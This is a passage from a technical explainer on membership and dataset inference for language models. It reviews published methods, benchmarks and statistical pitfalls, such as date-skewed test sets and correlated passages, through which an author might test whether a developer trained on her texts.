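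Duan and colleagues used a random split instead. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus with an official test set that the developers held out of training. Duan and colleagues took members from the training set and non-members from the test set, in seven domains including Wikipedia and computer code, and released the benchmark as MIMIR. They ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on the code from GitHub.

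They then kept the Wikipedia members and changed only the non-members. These are the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

| Score | Random non-members | Random non-members with little overlap | Articles from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.644 | 0.719 |
| zlib | 0.524 | 0.631 | 0.607 |
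| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.612 | 0.626 |

The model and the members are the same in every column, so the higher AUCs must come from the non-members. About a third or more of the seven-word sequences in the randomly chosen articles also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the newer articles. New names and topics make an article harder to predict, so older articles look like members by comparison. Duan and colleagues produced a similar effect without using dates, by keeping only non-members whose overlap with the training data was at most 20%.

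The same explanation fits Min-K%. *Pandora's White-Box*, a 2024 paper, found the method weak on a random split of the Pile. It suggests that non-members may contain more outlier words than members when they come from a later period, but not when both come from the same period.

### Classifiers that never consult the model

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) tested how well "blind" classifiers, which don't use the model, can identify its training data. On WikiMIA, one classifier extracted the dates from each excerpt and guessed "member" if the latest was before 2023. It found 52.3% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack with access to a model, Min-K%++, found 43.2%. Their word-counting classifier, described earlier, found 94.7%. Blind classifiers beat the best reported attack on all eight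 datasets the paper examined, which covered language and image models, but some margins were tiny. On arXiv papers from two adjacent months, the blind classifier found 2.7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, against 2.5% for the attack.

Matching members and non-members by year of publication does not always make them comparable. In *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024) matched books this way and reported an AUC of 0.856 for detecting whole books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain works. But the non-members had joined the library later, after it changed the text it adds to each file, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". Das and colleagues used such details to find 55.1% of the members at a false positive rate of 1%, about three times as many as the original attack found.

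Several of the same researchers then re-examined their own dataset in Meeus, Shilov and colleagues' *SoK* (2024). They removed the first and last tenth of each book to get rid of the added text, but a word-counting classifier still had an AUC of 0.889. One clue was old-fashioned spelling and vocabulary, which was more common in books added to the library earlier.

When a blind baseline does well, an attack may still be extracting information from the model, but nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the model and how much from the difference between the two groups of texts. Comparisons between attacks also become unreliable, since the apparent winner may just be better at telling old texts from new ones.

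Recent work has the same problem. Ke and colleagues report that their entropy correction improves average AUC by up to 3.5%. However, their main comparison uses WikiMIA and a set of Stack Exchange posts on which word counting alone has an AUC of 0.61. *Gap-K%* (2026), which scores how far each token falls short of the model's top prediction, also uses WikiMIA but adds MIMIR as a harder test.

Random splits largely remove the problem. In *SoK*, word counting had an AUC close to 0.5 on most random splits of the Pile. On MIMIR without GitHub, neither the older attacks nor five newer ones did significantly better than chance against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters.

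But filtering a random split afterwards can make members and non-members differ again. When Duan and colleagues kept as non-members only biomedical papers that overlapped little with the training data, the AUC of the loss attack rose from 0.506 to 0.780. Meeus and colleagues reached 0.783 on MIMIR's version of that filtered set by counting words. Filtering also explains the GitHub exception. So much code overlaps that removing near-duplicates left mostly unusual files as non-members, and word counting reached an AUC of 0.68 even with MIMIR's milder filter.

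Before Alice trusts any score, she should check whether she can distinguish the texts she suspects were in the training data from her comparison texts without using Bob's model. If a simple classifier based on word counts can separate them, she needs better comparison texts. Meeus and colleagues warn that subtler differences may remain even if the classifier fails, because word counts give only a lower bound on how different the groups are.

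### Size, length and repetition

Larger models are somewhat easier to attack when the training data stays the same. In Duan and colleagues' experiments on the whole Pile, the AUC of the reference-model attack rose from 0.511 at 160 million parameters to 0.558 at 12 billion. But developers usually train larger models on more data, which makes attacks harder. When Hayes and colleagues increased the data in proportion to model size, LiRA's AUC fell unevenly from 0.699 at 85 million parameters to 0.553 at about 1 billion.

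Longer texts should be easier to test because they contain more tokens that training could have affected. Shi and colleagues found higher AUCs for longer excerpts, but longer excerpts in WikiMIA may also contain more clues to their date. Hayes and colleagues' evidence is cleaner because their members and non-members came from the same random draw. The members that LiRA identified most reliably tended to be longer and to appear late in training.

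Using a long text is not enough to make these scores reliable, though. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) scored whole arXiv papers from the Pile under the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using eight passages of 1,024 tokens from each paper. At a false positive rate of 1%, perplexity detected 4.2% of members and Min-K% detected 3.8%. Their AUCs were 0.534 and 0.544, respectively.

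They did much better with a classifier that combined several scores and gave extra weight to the most suspicious passages. It had an AUC of 0.755 and found 15.6% of members at the same false positive rate. To train it, they needed papers known to be members or non-members. Alice would have to get these labels from Bob or infer them from public information about his data. The result is also surprising, because Meeus and colleagues found that a trained classifier did barely better than chance on whole arXiv papers from a random split of the Pile. A blind baseline on the same papers would help to show whether the new classifier detects training.

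Repetition makes a larger difference. Duan and colleagues found that AUCs rose roughly in line with the number of passes over the training data. In one of Hayes and colleagues' experiments, LiRA's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false positive rates, however, the attack found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones, so its most confident membership predictions did not become more reliable as the AUC rose.

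Alice has the best chance of detecting training when Bob has fine-tuned a public model on her text, because she can use the original model as a reference. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model for ten passes over 10,000 synthetic documents. They then divided the fine-tuned model's loss by the original model's loss, which gave an AUC of 0.807 and identified 10.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

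In a second experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for two passes over about 90,000 medical questions and answers. The same ratio had a similar AUC, 0.781, but found only 1.5% of members, hardly more than the 1% expected from guessing. Another method, which measures how much a record's likelihood changes when a partly masked copy precedes it, found 29.3%. Their trained combination of scores found 53.5%, with an AUC of 0.97.

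Alice also needs the version of her text that Bob trained on. Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each member with a random one and ran the loss attack again, with a threshold that flagged 10% of genuine non-members. The attack flagged none of the altered members. Random tokens are an extreme case, but when they replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning, the attack still flagged less than 3% of the members. If Bob trained on an edited copy of Alice's article, she could score her own version and wrongly conclude that he had never used the article.

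## Scoring a text when the model returns only replies

When Bob's service returns only replies, Alice can approximate the previous section's scores by giving the model the beginning of her text and measuring how closely its continuations match the rest, or by requesting one word at a time and estimating each word's probability from the replies. An older approach is to alter the prompt slightly and check whether the reply stays close to the true text. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, tried three versions of this older approach on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and got AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51.

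### Comparing whole continuations

*Sampling-based Pseudo-Likelihood for Membership Inference Attacks* (Kaneko, Ma et al., 2024) proposes SaMIA, a method that sends the first half of a text to the model ten times. It scores each continuation by ROUGE-1, the share of words in the true second half that also occur in the continuation. If the true second half is "the old harbour crane" and the model writes "the old sea wall", the score is 2/4, or 0.5. SaMIA averages the ten scores and classifies the text as training data if the average exceeds a threshold.

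On WikiMIA, SaMIA had average AUCs of 0.60 to 0.66 on four open models, about the same as scores based on likelihood. Its AUC rose with text length, from about 0.55 at 32 words to between 0.71 and 0.80 at 256. Some of this success may have little to do with memory, because ROUGE-1 favours long continuations, in which extra words are not penalised and may produce a match. When Kaneko and colleagues instead measured the share of the continuation's words that occurred in the true text, the AUC for Meta's OPT model fell from 0.66 to 0.51.

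*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by limiting each continuation to the length of the missing text. Its N-Gram Coverage Attack also ignores isolated matching words and counts only runs of words that the continuation shares with the true text. It computes the fraction of the true text that these runs cover for each of 50 or 100 continuations, then keeps the highest value. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) explains that using the maximum helps because a model may reproduce a passage almost word for word in only a few replies, which an average would hide.

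The attack's AUC depends heavily on which texts are used as non-members. On WikiMIA-24, which compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles written after March 2024, it had an AUC of 0.83 against GPT-4o. Hallinan and colleagues also built a harder test from two versions of the same articles, one from the end of 2016 and one from 2024 or later, and the AUC fell to 0.55. A newer version may share wording with the older one, so this test is difficult even if the model memorised the older version. But the two tests also rank the models' exposure differently. The attack had a higher AUC against GPT-4o than against the GPT-3.5 models on WikiMIA-24, and a lower one on the harder test. For Pythia models and texts from the Pile, where dates matter much less, the attack's AUC was 0.53 to 0.54, compared with 0.54 to 0.56 for the loss.

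Maricato tested whether sampled continuations improve a classifier that never queries the model. On WikiMIA, classifying texts by their word counts gave an AUC of 0.97, while scoring them by how much of the true continuation the model recovered gave 0.52. On MIMIR, word counts alone gave 0.646. Adding the sampled continuations raised this by 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.009 to 0.024, so the improvement could be zero.

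### Estimating one word at a time

Another weakness of whole continuations is that once the model writes "sea" where Alice wrote "harbour", it bases all its later words on a text that is no longer hers. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, avoid this by sending Alice's actual words up to each point and keeping only the next word of the reply. When they used whole continuations instead in their method, SimMIA, its AUC for 64-word texts on Pythia fell from 0.754 to 0.501.

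PETAL, by He and colleagues, needs the fewest replies of any method of this kind, one per token. It uses an embedding model, which represents words as lists of numbers, to measure how similar in meaning the model's choice is to Alice's. To turn this similarity into a probability, PETAL uses an older open model, GPT-2 XL, as a proxy. It fits a straight line relating similarity to log probability on the proxy, then applies the same line to the model under test. The slope varied little across four open models, from 3.47 to 3.83. If Bob's model answers "winch" where Alice wrote "crane", PETAL will give "crane" a fairly high probability even though the model never produced it.

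WPMIA, the method Niu and colleagues use to estimate word probabilities, replaces the proxy with repeated sampling. For each word xᵢ in Alice's text, it sends the preceding words M times and keeps the first word of each reply. Instead of counting only exact matches, it also gives partial credit for words with similar meanings:

p̂(xᵢ) = (1/M) Σⱼ exp((cos(xᵢ, x̂ⱼ) − 1)/τ)

Here x̂ⱼ is the word in the j-th reply, cos is its similarity to the true word, and τ controls how quickly the credit falls as similarity decreases. An identical word (similarity 1) gets full credit. With τ = 0.2, a word with similarity 0.8 gets a credit of 0.37 and one with similarity 0.2 gets 0.02. Suppose the true word after "the old harbour" is "crane", and the model's ten replies contain "winch" twice (similarity 0.8) and "wall" eight times (similarity 0.2). A simple count gives "crane" a probability of 0, whereas WPMIA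 gives it 0.088.

WPMIA then averages the logarithms over the L words of the text:

LL = (1/L) Σᵢ ln(p̂(xᵢ) + 10⁻⁸)

The tiny constant prevents the logarithm of zero. Finally, WPMIA repeats the whole procedure with two different prefixes in front of the text, one made of known non-members and one of known members. The score is

S = (LL with non-member prefix − LL with member prefix) / LL without a prefix.

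If the three averages are −2.33, −2.00 and −2.07, the score is (−0.33)/(−2.07), or 0.16. Higher scores suggest membership. SimMIA uses only the non-member prefix, works with raw similarities instead of logarithms, and computes a ratio for each word before averaging. Niu and colleagues warn that these ratios become unstable when the denominator is near zero. Computing WPMIA's ratio word by word reduced its AUC for 64-word texts from 0.865 to 0.488.

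### The cost and error of sampling

A word with a probability of 0.02 is missing from ten samples about 82% of the time and from 100 samples 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13). With simple counting, one missing word can dominate the score. Suppose Alice's estimates for "the", "old" and "harbour" are exactly right, and the true average for the phrase is −2.07. If "crane" never appears in ten replies, it contributes ln(10⁻⁸), or −18.4, and the estimated average is −5.70. If it appears once, the estimated average is −1.67.

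Taking more samples reduces the error slowly. After 100 samples, the standard error for "crane" is 0.014, which is 70% of the probability Alice is trying to measure. She would need about 4,900 samples to reduce it to 10%. Even if every word in a 32-word text had a probability of 0.1, 100 samples per word would leave a standard error of about 0.05 in the average log probability. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on a paper once raised that average by only 0.023.

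Partial credit makes Alice's estimate less erratic but changes what she is estimating. As the number of samples grows, WPMIA's p̂ approaches the average credit over all the words the model might produce, which is always higher than the probability of the true word. An ordinary word with many near-synonyms could therefore look better predicted than an unusual name.

WPMIA sends three requests, one for each context, each time it samples a word. A 32-word text with ten samples per word takes 3 × 10 × 32 = 960 requests. With 100 samples per word, a 1,000-word article would take 300,000 requests, and each would have to include all the preceding words. Niu and colleagues spent $267 on GPT-5-Chat to score 226 short texts with ten samples per word, or about $1.18 per text. Scoring the same texts with Gemini-2.5-Flash cost $78.

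WPMIA performs worse with fewer samples. In five repeated runs on Pythia, its average AUC for 32-word WikiMIA texts was 0.683 with ten samples per word and 0.845 with 100. Niu and colleagues also compared methods that generated roughly the same number of tokens. At the lowest token budget, SaMIA had an AUC of 0.513 and WPMIA 0.813. But SaMIA used ten requests per text, whereas WPMIA with 20 samples per word needs 1,920 requests for a 32-word text. Alice usually has to pay for the text she sends too, so WPMIA would cost her more than SaMIA even if both generated the same number of tokens.

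### What the prefixes may be detecting

WPMIA's best results depend on the prefixes. On Pythia, its AUCs for WikiMIA texts of 32 to 128 words were about 0.85 with both prefixes but only 0.55 to 0.62 without them. The non-member prefix consists of recent Wikipedia articles and the member prefix of old ones, so the score could reflect which period Alice's text resembles rather than whether Bob trained on it.

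An experiment by Yi and Li makes this explanation more plausible. They replaced SimMIA's usual non-member prefix with older Wikipedia texts from MIMIR, which come from the Pile. SimMIA's AUC on Pythia fell from 0.70–0.75 to about 0.51. Yi and Li attribute this drop to a change of domain, but both sets of prefixes came from Wikipedia, though the articles differed in date and subject matter.

Prefixes also help much less on MIMIR, where members and non-members do not differ systematically by date. ReCaLL, the earlier method that uses token probabilities and a non-member prefix, had an AUC of 0.861 on 32-word WikiMIA texts, against 0.635 for the plain loss. Over MIMIR's seven domains, ReCaLL averaged 0.732 and WPMIA 0.731, against 0.744 for the loss.

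That average is itself inflated, because WPMIA and SimMIA were both tested on the filtered version of MIMIR, whose low-overlap non-members are easier to tell from members. WPMIA's AUC was 0.882 on code and 0.742 on biomedical papers, but only 0.569 on general web pages and 0.560 on posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. Meeus and colleagues' word counting had scored above 0.742 on the biomedical papers.

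Alice also needs suitable prefixes. When Niu and colleagues swapped one of the seven texts in each prefix with one from the other prefix, the AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.798. When they swapped three, it fell to 0.487. Prefixes made of GitHub code with correct membership labels gave 0.565, so prefixes from an unrelated domain help little. Alice can have models write both prefixes, which gave 0.753. Otherwise, she has to find texts similar to her own that Bob almost certainly trained on and others that he almost certainly did not, which may reintroduce the difference in dates.

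### Results on commercial models

To test current commercial models, Yi and Li built WikiMIA-25. Its members are Wikipedia texts about events added in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are about events added between March and September 2025. With ten samples per word, Niu and colleagues obtained these results for WPMIA:

| Model | AUC | Members found at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.910 | 67.3% |
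| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.782 | 36.5% |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 0.663 | 22.1% |

These labels are inferred from dates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic very probably trained on old Wikipedia articles, but they have not confirmed using these particular texts. The gap of eight years or more between the two groups is a more serious problem. GPT-5-Chat may predict the older texts better because its training data included more about the events of 2015 and 2016 from other sources. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* uses replies to test whether a model was trained on any information about a person or organisation, and its AUC for people was as high as 0.97. If a model's replies can show that it was trained on information about a subject, they are weak evidence that it was trained on one particular text about that subject.

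Chat models also do not normally continue a text, so Yi and Li instructed them to return only the next word, and Niu and colleagues did the same. The replies show how often a model gives each word when given that instruction. These frequencies may differ from the probabilities the model would assign to Alice's text.

The percentages in the table come from 113 members and 113 non-members, so a 5% false positive rate allows only five wrong accusations. A few unusual non-members could move the threshold considerably. Yi and Li reported that SimMIA had an AUC of 0.867 on Claude-4.5-Haiku and identified 51.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate. When Niu and colleagues ran the method again, they got 0.605 and 6.2%. Different prefix texts may explain part of the drop. In Yi and Li's experiments on Pythia, SimMIA's AUC for 32-word texts was 0.777 with the prefix texts most similar to the text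 under test and 0.583 with the least similar. Whatever the cause, Alice should not rely on a single run against a commercial model.

### What Alice loses without probabilities

With an open model, researchers can compare methods directly by giving the probabilities to one and hiding them from another. The following AUCs are for Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters on WikiMIA. The dates in WikiMIA inflate the AUCs in both columns, but the model and benchmark are the same.

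| Score | Length | Replies only, 100 samples per word | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 32 words | 0.599 | 0.635 |
| | 64 words | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| | 128 words | 0.651 | 0.652 |
| Ratio using a non-member prefix | 32 words | 0.755 | 0.861 |
| | 64 words | 0.772 | 0.898 |
| | 128 words | 0.762 | 0.874 |

The top half compares simple counting with the loss, and the bottom half compares WPMIA's estimate with ReCaLL. Counting performs almost as well as the loss when the score is a plain average, perhaps because errors for individual words partly cancel out. The gap is larger with a prefix, where Alice is looking for a small change between two noisy estimates. WPMIA closes most of this gap by adding a member prefix, but ReCaLL has no such prefix, so the two are not compared on equal terms.

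With ten samples, as in the tests of commercial models, Alice can lose more. On WikiMIA-25, ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.910 on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, and WPMIA had 0.659. At a false positive rate of 5%, ReCaLL found 43.4% of members and WPMIA found 23.0%.

PETAL came close to the true perplexity with far fewer requests. On 32-word WikiMIA texts, He and colleagues found that both had an AUC of 0.64 on Pythia. At a false positive rate of 1%, PETAL identified 4.9% of members and perplexity identified 6.2%. PETAL did worse on arXiv papers, with an AUC of 0.58 compared with 0.66 for perplexity, possibly because GPT-2 XL handles mathematical markup badly.

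Yi and Li also made the comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model whose interface returns probabilities for the tokens it generates. SimMIA's AUC on WikiMIA-25 was 0.853 with replies alone, 0.870 when they could also see how the model divided text into tokens, and 0.937 with the probabilities. If Bob's service offers even this limited information, Alice should use it.

### Asking the model to pick the original

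DE-COP, which Duarte and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests for membership with a multiple-choice quiz. Another language model writes three paraphrases of a passage, and the model under test has to choose the original from the four versions. Alice asks the question 24 times, once for each possible order of the answers, because models tend to favour certain positions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. A higher score does not by itself show training, because the model may be able to tell human prose from machine-written paraphrases, so Alice also needs scores for passages that Bob cannot have trained on.

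For a passage of n tokens, Hallinan and colleagues estimate that DE-COP's quiz uses about 100n tokens, twice as many as their own attack with 50 continuations. They ran DE-COP on BookMIA, which compares excerpts from famous books with excerpts from books published after 2023. Its AUCs were 0.84 and 0.85 on two GPT-3.5 chat models and 0.68 on a third GPT-3.5 model. On Wikipedia texts, a set of fine-tuning data and the Pile, it was close to chance, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.56. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that weaker models are bad at answering the question. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUC was also 0.50 on WikiMIA-24 for GPT-4o, a stronger model. However, GPT-4o had also written the paraphrases, so it may have been more likely to pick its own wording.

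The best-known use of DE-COP is a 2025 study by Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*. They tested OpenAI's models on 34 books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, separating passages behind a paywall from those in free previews. On the paywalled passages, the test had an AUC of 0.82 for GPT-4o, which they took as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on the books without permission.

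The study compared books published before the model's cutoff with newer ones. Technical books change quickly, so GPT-4o might have recognised the original wording of the older books more easily because it knew the software they describe. Rosenblat and colleagues tried to rule this out with GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff and scored close to chance. That helps, but a smaller model may be worse at using both its memory and its general knowledge, so its low score does not show which of them GPT-4o relied on. An AUC based on 34 books is also imprecise. One of the researchers, Tim O'Reilly, founded the company whose books they tested, which gives others a reason to repeat the experiment independently.

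Even if GPT-4o was trained on the passages, the quiz cannot show how OpenAI obtained them. Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledged that users might have pasted excerpts into ChatGPT, and the text could also have come from an unauthorised copy on the web.

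## Testing a whole corpus against held-out text

Most scores for a single text barely beat guessing, but Alice usually has many texts, and developers who scrape a website tend to take all of it. If Bob trained on her archive, the scores of thousands of documents will shift slightly in the same direction, and averaging them can reveal a shift too small to see in any one document. Dataset inference looks for this shift by comparing the archive with held-out text of the same kind.

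### The procedure

Maini and colleagues adapted dataset inference to language models in 2024. Suppose Alice wrote 8,000 exercises, published a random half and kept the rest private. The published exercises are the suspect set and the private ones are the held-out set. Following the description in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, she would:

1. Split each set at random into two halves, A and B.
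2. Compute 52 scores for every text in the A halves, including perplexity, Min-K%, compression ratios, and comparisons with altered copies and reference models.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts 0 for suspect texts and 1 for held-out texts. Its weights combine the 52 scores into one.
4. Apply these weights to the B halves and run a one-sided t-test of whether the suspect texts have a lower average than the held-out texts.

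The t-test divides the difference between the two averages by the amount chance alone would typically produce. Alice needs separate halves because a regression on 52 scores will always find some combination of them that separates the texts it was fitted to, even if the differences are accidental. An accidental pattern in the A halves should not recur in the B halves.

Maini and colleagues treated a p-value below 0.1 as a detection, so even a valid test would flag Bob one time in ten when he is innocent. The t-test's null hypothesis is only that the suspect texts' average score is at least as high as the held-out texts' average. To conclude from a difference in averages that Bob trained on the suspect texts, Alice has to assume that the two sets would have scored alike if he had trained on neither.

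### How many texts Alice needs

Suppose training lowers the combined score by d standard deviations. For a one-sided test at the 1% level with a 90% chance of detecting the shift, the number of texts in each group is about

n = 2(2.326 + 1.282)² / d² = 26 / d².

A value drawn from a standard bell curve exceeds 2.326 with probability 1% and 1.282 with probability 10%. With d = 0.1, Alice needs about 2,600 texts per group. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a shift of d = 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.528, which is too small to be useful for judging a single text.

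| AUC for one text | Shift in standard deviations | Texts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 20,700 |
| 0.528 | 0.10 | 2,600 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 820 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 200 |

Halving the shift quadruples the number of texts needed. These numbers count only the B halves, so with an even split Alice needs twice as many texts in total.

Dataset inference often misses small collections. In *Perturb Your Data*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline for their own method. They continued training a small Pythia model on 5 billion tokens of other text plus collections of 500 documents. For the four collections in the training data, dataset inference gave p-values of 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.49, none of which would pass at the 1% level. This is unsurprising, because with 500 texts per group, a test at that level has only a 23% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard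 deviations.

Dataset inference needs fewer texts when its score is better. Łapacz and Pawlak (2026), in *Anchored or Drifting*, repeatedly feed a model's output back to it as the next input and measure how quickly the results drift from the original. Adding these measurements reduced the sample needed to reach a p-value of 0.01 in 61 of 86 settings, which included image generators. Their language experiments used a filtered version of MIMIR, so differences between the training and held-out texts may account for some of the gain.

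### Why a difference in style looks like training

The t-test detects a difference between the averages whatever its cause. If Alice's published exercises are easier to predict than her private ones by 0.1 standard deviations, the test with 2,600 texts per group will flag Bob 90% of the time even if he didn't train on them. The regression makes a false positive more likely because it gives weight to whichever of the 52 scores best separate the two sets, including those that pick up the difference in style.

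Collecting more texts makes the problem worse. A larger sample protects Alice against chance differences between the groups, but it also makes a slight mismatch in style more likely to produce a small p-value. With 2,600 texts per group, a difference in style of 0.02 standard deviations raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 5%. With 100,000 per group, the same difference raises it to 98%.

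Even a random split can produce a false positive if the texts are counted incorrectly. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* describes an experiment with 1,400 posts by one blogger. The researchers shuffled the posts, fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of them for one epoch, and split the rest into a non-member set and a held-out set. They then ran dataset inference on the non-members, taking five to 25 passages from each post. The p-value was 0.002 with five passages per post and below 0.001 with more, although the model had trained on none of these posts.

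A likely explanation for the false positives is that the t-test treats passages as independent, although passages from one post share a subject and vocabulary. The paper attributes them to differences in topic, but a random split of posts should make the groups exchangeable, including in topic. Suppose Alice takes 20 passages from each of 50 posts, and the scores of passages from the same post have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be if the passages were independent. Her 1,000 passages carry about as much information as 208 independent ones, and a test at the nominal 1% level has a false positive rate of about 14%. She can avoid this by averaging the scores within each post and treating the post as a single observation. She should also keep all passages from a post in the same half, A or B, so that the regression cannot learn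 features specific to a post that reappears in the test.

### Generating the held-out text

Most authors have no random held-out set, and unpublished drafts are a poor substitute. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* proposes Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which uses a language model to generate a held-out set.

To create held-out text, the paper's method cuts Alice's documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens and shuffles them. It fine-tunes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on some of the snippets, then gives the model the beginnings of the others and has it write new endings. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set. A small classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of 0.52. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase Alice's texts does not work, because the same kind of classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals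 with an AUC of 0.99, partly because words like "remarkable" and "moreover" were much more common in the paraphrases.

The remaining difference still makes a direct comparison misleading. The original t-test on real and generated endings gave a p-value below 0.001 whether or not the target model had trained on the real ones. The researchers therefore added a control that uses two classifiers, one given only the text and the other also given membership scores computed with Bob's model. Each classifier estimates the probability that an ending is generated. For each snippet, the test measures how much a classifier's estimates differ between the real and generated endings, then compares that difference between the two classifiers.

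Suppose the text-only classifier gives a generated ending 0.53 and the real one 0.49, a gap of 0.04. The second classifier, which also uses the scores from Bob's model, gives them 0.58 and 0.46, so the gap grows by 0.08 to 0.12. A one-sided t-test over 1,000 such pairs checks whether the average increase in the gap is greater than zero.

The method also restricts the weights on the membership scores to positive values. Generated endings are often simpler than human writing, so a model may predict them better even if it never trained on the human version. Without the restriction, the regression could give perplexity a negative weight and treat *high* perplexity as a sign of training, which would produce false positives.

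On the blog posts, the new test gave a p-value of 0.01 for members and 0.13 for non-members. On 16 parts of the Pile, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, it detected every member set at the 5% level and flagged no non-member set. But four non-member sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so they would have been false positives at the 10% level that Maini and colleagues used.

The control works only if the text-only classifier already detects every difference between real and generated text that the scores could reveal. Otherwise, an advantage for the second classifier need not come from membership. The text-only classifier in these experiments was a two-layer network trained from scratch on 2,000 endings. Bob's model has learned far more about language, and Koike and colleagues' results suggest that membership scores are also good at detecting machine-written text. Bob could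 therefore argue that his model merely helped the second classifier recognise the generated endings. Alice could answer him by running the same test with a comparable model that had never trained on her texts.

### Two methods that avoid the usual comparison

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no held-out text. It computes the average log-likelihood per token of each text in a collection twice, first alone and then with another text from the same collection in front of it. The added text usually helps a model predict an unfamiliar collection by revealing its format and vocabulary. If the model has already learned the collection, the added text helps little and may interfere with what the model has memorised.

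The contamination score is the fraction of texts for which the example lowers the log-likelihood. If one exercise goes from −2.07 to −1.90 and another from −1.20 to −1.25, only the second counts. As a rule of thumb, a score above 0.8 suggests strong contamination, one below 0.6 suggests none, and anything in between is inconclusive. Without a group of comparison texts, CoDeC produces no p-value, and Alice cannot tell what score her collection would have received from a model that wasn't trained on it.

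Both CoDeC and the earlier forms of dataset inference need token probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes CatShift, which uses only the model's replies. The name refers to catastrophic forgetting, where training on new data overwrites what a model learned before. Alice fine-tunes Bob's model on part of her corpus, then gives it the first halves of her other documents and compares its continuations with those it produced before fine-tuning. She repeats the procedure with text that Bob cannot have used. The hypothesis is that fine-tuning on familiar data changes the model's output more, because it reactivates what the model already learned. Alice uses a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to check whether the sizes of the changes differ between the two corpora.

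The test is "token-only" in that Alice reads only tokens from the model. But she also needs a suitable set of non-members and permission to fine-tune the model, so a service that only answers prompts is not enough. She must also trust Bob not to update the underlying model between her two rounds of questions.

On 22 parts of the Pile, CatShift distinguished training sets from validation sets with an AUC of 0.979 for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Maini and colleagues' method had an AUC of 0.789. At the 10% level, CatShift detected 15 of the 22 training sets with no false positives. Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's interface, for about $156 per dataset. The p-value was 0.00006 for books believed to be in GPT-3.5's training data and 0.711 for newer books. The GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence than the Pile results because the two groups of books came from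 different periods.

### From one verdict to a list of documents

Dataset inference tests the corpus as a whole, but a publisher may also want to know which articles to name in a complaint. The statistical framework of Niu and colleagues, whose results for single documents appeared earlier, also covers whole collections and lists of suspected documents.

It cuts each document into chunks and scores each chunk with the classifier described earlier, which Alice has to train on documents she knows to be members or non-members. She then ranks each chunk among chunks from known non-members and computes its p-value with the formula Cooper and colleagues use for their controls.

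A long paper may contain only one passage that the model remembers well, and averaging could hide it. The framework therefore uses a Cauchy combination, which gives very small p-values a great deal of weight. For J chunks with p-values p₁ to p_J, the document score is

T = (1/J) Σ cot(πpⱼ).

Suppose a document has five chunks with p-values of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their cotangents are 318.31, 0.32, 0, −0.32 and −0.73, so T = 317.58/5 = 63.5. The standard formula converts this to a p-value:

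p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π = 0.005.

The average of the five p-values is 0.44, which would not look suspicious. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by five, also gives 0.005. The Cauchy combination does better when several chunks are suspicious. If two chunks have p-values of 0.01 and the other three have 0.5, it gives 0.025, while Bonferroni gives 0.05. But the Cauchy combination can also lose evidence, because a chunk with a p-value of 0.999 exactly cancels one with 0.001. The framework limits how close p-values can get to 0 or 1, but the limit is the same at both ends, so this cancellation can still happen.

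The conversion formula is exact if the chunk p-values are independent and uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis. Chunks of the same document share topics, so their p-values may not be independent, and Niu and colleagues do not rely on the formula for accusations. Instead, they compute T for a separate calibration set of non-member documents, rank Alice's document among them, and calculate its p-value from that rank with the same formula they use for the chunks. Alice would need at least 199 calibration documents to report a p-value of 0.005.

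To test the whole collection, the framework compares all the document scores from Alice's corpus with all the scores from the calibration set, after mapping both to the range from 0 to 1. Its statistic is the energy distance,

2E|U − V| − E|U − U′| − E|V − V′|,

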